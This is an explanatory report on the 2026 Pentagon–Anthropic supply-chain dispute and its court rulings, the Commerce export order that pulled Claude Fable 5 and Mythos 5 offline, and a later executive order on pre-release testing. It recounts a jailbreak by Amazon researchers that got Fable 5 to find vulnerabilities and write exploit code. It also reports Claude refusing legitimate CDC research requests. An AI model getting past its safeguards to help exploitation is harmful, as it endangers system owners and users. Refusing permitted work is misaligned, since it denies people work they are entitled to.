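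That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room for exceptions.

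Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human supervision, though he accepted in a public statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could not read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared.

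The Pentagon's best argument was that a commander needs to know before an operation whether a system will work, and cannot wait while a supplier decides whether its terms allow the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, Anthropic could veto any use that needed an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes a more general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology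 keeping control over lawful military uses.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had "no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the exceptions would have restricted the Pentagon little. The disagreement was over who would decide whether a particular programme counted as mass surveillance. Anthropic wanted the contract to contain its own prohibition, while the Pentagon wanted to rely on the law as its own lawyers read it.

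### From an ultimatum to two designations

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

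Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential. A department could hold both views about a supplier it needs but does not trust. But it would then want to replace the supplier carefully, and the Pentagon's actions that week do not look careful.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order, which announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's compute and also sell cloud services to the military. Government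 lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose it.

Michael wrote the justification afterwards, in a four-page memo on Monday 2 March in which he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under two procurement laws. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and had been negotiating with the company for months. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letters, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received one of the determinations only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

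The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and applies across federal procurement. Challenges under FASCSA go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Jones Walker explains. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the FASCSA designation there. It challenged the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, before Lin in San Francisco.

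Civilian agencies obeyed Trump within hours or days. Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic, and a company with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

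In court the government described a much narrower ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department conceded that the section 3252 designation let contractors keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Companies that depended on military contracts were still at risk, because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could punish one that kept dealing with Anthropic by not hiring it again.

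### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic. Published excerpts allow use for all lawful purposes and bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers.

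OpenAI's weapons clause gives the Pentagon much more freedom than Anthropic's would have. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and the department can rewrite it. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold regardless of department policy. The two companies were closer on surveillance, because OpenAI's added clause covers the purchased data that worried Amodei. But the clause ties the limit to existing law and covers only intentional surveillance, which leaves room for dispute over what it prohibits.

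OpenAI also relied on technical control, saying it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and keep cleared employees involved. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken over work his company was losing, but his objection can be checked against the contract's wording. A filter can block some requests, but it may be unable to detect when an innocent-looking request to sort names is part of a surveillance programme.

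xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February 2026. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly says that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no veto over lawful operations. That wording is close to Anthropic's on paper. Without a right to object, though, Google would have difficulty enforcing it.

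None of the three contracts is fully public, so they cannot be compared precisely. In the known terms, the rivals' limits mostly follow the law or the Pentagon's own policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses permitted by both the law and Pentagon policy.

Anthropic's rivals gained from its exclusion, but there is no evidence that they caused it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In his memo, Amodei blamed Anthropic's treatment on its failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. If he was right, the exclusion was political favouritism rather than regulatory capture.

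### Adversaries and manipulators

Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it due process and misused section 3252. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1.

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Michael argued in his memo that restrictive contract terms met this definition because they gave Anthropic an "operational veto". Lin replied that Congress was concerned with hidden attacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it found them unacceptable.

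FASCSA refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to "an adversary", and its list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without hostile intent. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The majority could therefore accept that Anthropic had acted without bad motives and still uphold the designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority did not disagree with Lin's reading of section 3252.

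Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" covers only deceptive or subversive manipulation because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Judges often limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things like those listed before it. The list also includes extracting data, which a supplier can do for innocent reasons, and this somewhat supports the majority. But Henderson has the better argument about consequences. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

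Contractors' lawyers have similar worries. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Sending out updates could also count as manipulating a product. If nearly every software supplier meets the definition, their main protection is the secretary's judgment about which of them to exclude.

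The courts also differed in how far they deferred to that judgment. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It had been similarly cautious in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the war with Iran. As MeriTalk reported, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtained AI in wartime. Lin agreed that the government deserved deference, but held that deference could not make up for the lack of any concrete reason to expect sabotage.

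Both laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found that Hegseth had asserted this without explaining which alternatives he had considered, and that his letters to Congress left out the discussion the law required. She thought the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and uncertain review of each system that used Claude.

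The government had not given Anthropic advance notice or a chance to reply. The D.C. Circuit called this harmless because hearing from the company would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That is probably true, since Hegseth had already declared his decision "final", but the court's reasoning makes a right to be heard worthless whenever an official has made up his mind. A reply would also have been useful in this case, because Anthropic later refuted the memo's main technical claim in court.

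### Why training counted as a risk

Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded that it could not access, change or shut down a copy once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The government produced no evidence to the contrary and dropped the claim. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that its real concern was a future version, which Anthropic might secretly train to behave differently.

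The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Anthropic could enforce its limits through training alone. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse something, the tendency is in the weights, so every copy carries it into the Pentagon's systems without further action by Anthropic. The company's inability to change a deployed copy therefore does not remove the risk, and it also means that Anthropic could not quickly correct a refusal during an operation. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

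The majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude had refused requests from government researchers, apparently the problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also discussed. The agency was using Anthropic's commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, the government said Anthropic had questioned whether its terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Lin found that one executive had raised a question with a contractor and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon he had no objection. The incidents show that a model can refuse useful work and that contract terms can cause uncertainty, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would make Claude Gov fail in combat.

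Testing also reduces the risk. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude with prompts like those they expect to use, and the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. Lin saw no evidence that this process was inadequate. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that, at the oral argument in May, Katsas was more concerned with the model the military would need "three months from now", which he expected to be totally different. Tests can cover only some situations, and a model might refuse in a rare one that nobody tried.

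But every large language model has that problem. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI may be able to change what the Pentagon's users can do after deployment, because it runs its own safety systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on the theoretical possibility that Anthropic could push updates.

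Every developer can restrict a model through training, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends on the word "willing". Under the majority's reading of FASCSA, a supplier's reasons for restricting its product are irrelevant. But the Pentagon still had to guess what Anthropic would do, and it based much of that guess on the company's statements in negotiations and in public.

### Lost contract or punishment for speech

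The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech, but does not require the government to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. Lin found that Anthropic's speech had caused the punishment. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of a "master class in arrogance", and Michael complained in a memo that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the restrictions had been in force for two years before anyone in the department recorded a concern about supply-chain risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had become public.

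The majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits. That changed in February, when Anthropic finally refused the clause. Lin drew a different conclusion from the continued negotiations. She thought officials could hardly have believed that Anthropic was a saboteur if they were still trying to sign a contract the day after the designation.

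The timing fits either a failed negotiation or punishment, because Anthropic refused the clause and criticised it in public at the same time. The breadth of the government's orders is better evidence, and it makes them look much more like punishment. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop, or why a company that sold boots to the army could not use Claude to answer its customers.

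Lin considered all the orders together, while the D.C. Circuit had before it only the FASCSA designation, which is easier to explain as a purchasing decision. This difference reduces the conflict between the courts but doesn't remove it, because Lin found that the formal designation was itself retaliatory and, as Mondaq notes, both cases rest on the same operative facts and record. Lin also put the burden on the government to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet.

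The government's behaviour later in the spring supports her. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The D.C. Circuit found continued cooperation unpersuasive because it was limited. Officials might also use a product they distrust if nothing else is as good. But an agency that feared secret sabotage seems unlikely to choose a new model from the suspected saboteur for sensitive work.

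### Where the ban stands

Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Public reports show no decision as of early December. Full-court rehearings are rare, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

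Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider orders she found unlawful. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that after her provisional ruling in March, the administration removed the supply-chain labels in that case and took other steps to let government employees and contractors use Claude again. The government appealed the March ruling to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had decided. For now, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own contracts.

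It is unclear how far the Pentagon has gone in removing Claude. An order of 5 March gave its offices 180 days to do so, until the beginning of September, and Mondaq gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity. The passing of these deadlines does not show that the work is finished. As of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which Steptoe says it must do to apply the ban broadly.

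Until then, contractors need to act only when a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing. Even a full FASCSA order covers only what a company uses "as part of the performance of the contract". It is less clear whether that includes an accounting program with Claude inside it, or a tool that the same employees use for civilian work. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic entirely because that is easier than checking every use. Anthropic can therefore lose customers whom the ban does not legally cover.

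The exclusion has not crippled Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since then. Lin gave little weight to such figures because her injunction had blocked the most damaging measures since March. Nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared if Hegseth's ban on doing business with it had taken effect.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's claim that elected governments should decide on lawful military use is sound but incomplete. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict the armed forces or cut their funding, but they have no such power over Amodei. If every supplier added its own rules, soldiers would have to work under private policies that nobody had voted for. Amodei accepted part of this when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

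But in secret programmes, the executive branch often decides for itself what is lawful. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised. Government lawyers had defended the programme for years, and it stayed secret until Snowden's leaks. An "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed officials to use an AI company's model in such a programme for as long as they believed it was legal. The clause also does not address uses that Congress has never considered, such as combining purchased data on millions of people.

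A government's right to decide how its military fights does not entitle it to any particular company's help. A democracy can compel a supplier, but normally through a law with limits and procedures. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but didn't, so no court has decided whether the government can use it to force a developer to remove restrictions from a model.

Anthropic's claim that a supplier may decline to sell for some uses is also sound in its simple form. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails, which is a good reason to listen to the developer about autonomous weapons. That reason lapses if Claude becomes reliable enough, but Anthropic and the Pentagon would need an agreed way to tell, and neither has proposed one in public.

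The surveillance exception is a political judgment, and a company's right to make one does not depend on whether people agree with its politics. Another developer could refuse to let its model help defend an ally it disliked. Such a refusal would matter little while the military had other suppliers, but a great deal if only one company had a model good enough for the job.

Selling with conditions also differs from declining to sell. Anthropic had already delivered Claude and wanted its conditions to govern how the Pentagon used it. But Anthropic could not see the prompts or enforce its usage policy on a deployed copy, so its exceptions depended on the Pentagon keeping a promise. This undermines the Pentagon's claim that the contract gave Anthropic a veto over operations. It also means the exceptions would have given Americans little protection from a government prepared to violate them in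 secret.

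## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer in the world, just after the Commerce Department forbade it to let any foreign national use them without an export licence. Anthropic was able to switch off these models, which it ran itself, but not the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The order was the first known use of US export controls to restrict access to a particular AI model.

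### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another source told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

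The two sides describe the hours before the order differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and provided no further details.

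Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to give a foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let approved organisations use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

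Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Other agencies had been involved informally. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### Why everyone lost access

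Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries, which a company can do fairly well by checking location. But location doesn't establish citizenship. A French engineer working in Boston would count as a foreign national under the order unless she had permanent residence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at login, the order took effect immediately, and each mistake could have been a crime. Blocking everyone was therefore the only quick way to be sure of complying.

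Business customers had the same problem with their own staff and contractors. Many had connected Claude to their own software, so an employee could use Fable 5 without logging in to Anthropic's website. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that these companies might have to control which foreign staff and contractors could reach the model indirectly, including through systems that automatically switch to the newest version.

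The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology and security researcher at the University of California, complained that it "even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic from doing research and development" (Reuters, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*, 2026). Law professor Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

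Anthropic's explanation is stronger for Fable 5, which had a mass market, than for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had only a small number of partners, so Anthropic might have been able to check its users organisation by organisation within a few days. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests in passing that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make every customer feel the order's effects, but there is no evidence that Anthropic chose it for that reason.

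On 26 June the government stopped restricting access by nationality within approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. If officials were willing to let a foreign engineer at an approved company use Mythos 5, the first order was much broader than they needed.

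### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters concerned particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

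The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the provision before. The second was a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

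Neither provision settles whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the model.

Export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would affect only foreign employees who handle them.

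The regulations give some support for controlling a model's answers, because they define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If Claude explained how to build a controlled cyberweapon, its answer might count as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's order was not about particular answers. The order named the two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

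That leaves access, where Commerce's own past advice weighed against the order. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. In 2016, BIS added that merely having potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress, also suggested that BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

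The government's best reply would be that access allows distillation, which transfers part of the technology even though the weights themselves are not transferred. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The danger of distillation would also be a much stronger reason to restrict suspicious bulk use than to stop a Canadian from asking one question.

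The order's worldwide scope is even harder to defend. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation on military intelligence covers a defined set of countries, and Lutnick applied it to citizens of every country except the United States.

Experts disagreed about the letter's legal basis. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He also thought a ban on all foreign access would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

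Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the order restricted "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably gave the company most of what it was asking for. The November rule on renting chips does not depend on the theory that using a model is an export.

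### What Amazon found

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had been testing Fable 5. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government treated the jailbreak as serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said it concerned the "operability of a cyber weapon". He claimed that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials had imposed the controls reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

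Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave users nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities: Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models the company tested could also write the code for the single exploit. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 would not have kept this help from a Chinese hacker, who could have got it from a Chinese model such as Kimi.

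Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it had some outside support. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios the government's response "seems way out of line". She said the model had done what people defending computer systems need it to do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers did not share its leaders' alarm.

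But Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer the government's concern. Weaker models can find those flaws, but they lack the other Mythos abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block. Someone who got past those safeguards once might find a way to reach those abilities too. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, which would explain why the government did not restrict GPT-5.5. Anthropic says nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing by the company, outside groups and the American and British governments. It also admits that someone will probably find one eventually. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

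The order may have had reasons besides the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. According to a Washington Post report described in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied there was any basis for linking it to China.

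This dispute fits the order better than the jailbreak does. Lutnick's legal grounds concerned foreign military intelligence, and he restricted Mythos 5 as well, though Amazon had tested Fable 5. He also let Mythos 5 return first, to American organisations, despite its weaker safeguards. Officials may have worried about who Anthropic's partners were at least as much as about what the public could get from Fable.

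### Amazon's interests

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and has put in at least $13 billion since 2023. It supplies Anthropic with compute and sells Claude to its own cloud customers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter, presumably because Amazon's stake had risen in value. Amazon's own Nova models compete with Claude. Amazon was also among the first companies to get access to Mythos, so that it could repair its own software.

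Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company promptly reported the jailbreak to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call scheduled about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model. Axios's sources make the approach sound more deliberate. They say Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called. Amazon says only that governments often consult it on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

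Everything beyond this about Amazon's motives is conjecture. It may have been alarmed, since a cloud company has good reason to fear a tool that helps hackers. It might also have wanted to slow a rival developer, but that would have meant damaging a very valuable investment shortly before Anthropic planned to go public, to help Amazon's own models, which get much less attention. Jassy almost certainly knew that the administration was hostile to Anthropic, which it had already designated a supply-chain risk, but nobody has shown that he expected an export ban.

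### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to detect the technique Amazon's researchers had used. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

Anthropic admitted that the classifier would interrupt harmless, routine coding and debugging more often than before. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and would not answer basic biology questions. (The article discloses that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.) Other users objected to new limits on how much they could use Fable 5 without paying extra, but Anthropic did not present those limits as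 part of its deal with the government.

Anthropic also made four commitments. It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks. It will provide staff and compute for joint research, and it will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for testing and security. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

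As part of that effort, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The scale would have been useful in June, when the two sides had no agreed way to describe what Amazon had found. But it would also let the largest companies define when the government should worry about their products, so smaller developers have reason to want a say in it.

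The government dropped the licence requirement and apparently also its reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best model and accepted a more restrictive product and new obligations to officials. It did not concede that the order was justified. Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models after independent assessment, but Anthropic objected to the order's secrecy and lack of a published standard.

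Washington probably gained more control over model releases than the written terms suggest. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No statute required Anthropic to get approval. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the list of permitted organisations "at any time". On 30 June, after the controls were lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5. One person familiar with the order told Axios that it created a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not want to defy the White House. Two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

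### Reactions abroad

Allied organisations that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems lost access without warning. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, said the shutdown hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The shutdown also shook trust around the world in the reliability of American AI, according to a Washington Post article republished by Rep. Liccardo's office. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in how they regulate AI. In Seoul, another Anthropic executive told reporters he was confident the models would return within days.

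None of these accounts names a government or customer that changed its supplier or policy because of the shutdown. Eighteen days left little time for either, and customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 without leaving Anthropic. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive partners. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts the same, but a country that wants its own model will need years of work and many chips, the best of which are also under American export controls.

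## A classified threshold for frontier models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that lets officials test a powerful model in secret before its release and help choose who gets it first. Officially, developers take part voluntarily. The detailed rules were still unpublished in October.

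### The first users of Mythos

Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic initially gave about 50 organisations, including Amazon, access through an early-access programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to about 200 organisations, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

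These organisations could use the model to search their own code for flaws, then repair them before an attacker found them. Others benefited too, since a repair to a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update. But a bank outside the programme could not use Mythos to check a payment system that no other organisation ran.

Anthropic ran the programme and decided who joined, but the government soon became involved. The 111 organisations that officials reportedly approved and the 50 or so that Anthropic added total about 160, not 200. The figures may refer to different dates or different versions of the model, and outsiders cannot reconcile them without a full membership list.

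### What the order provides

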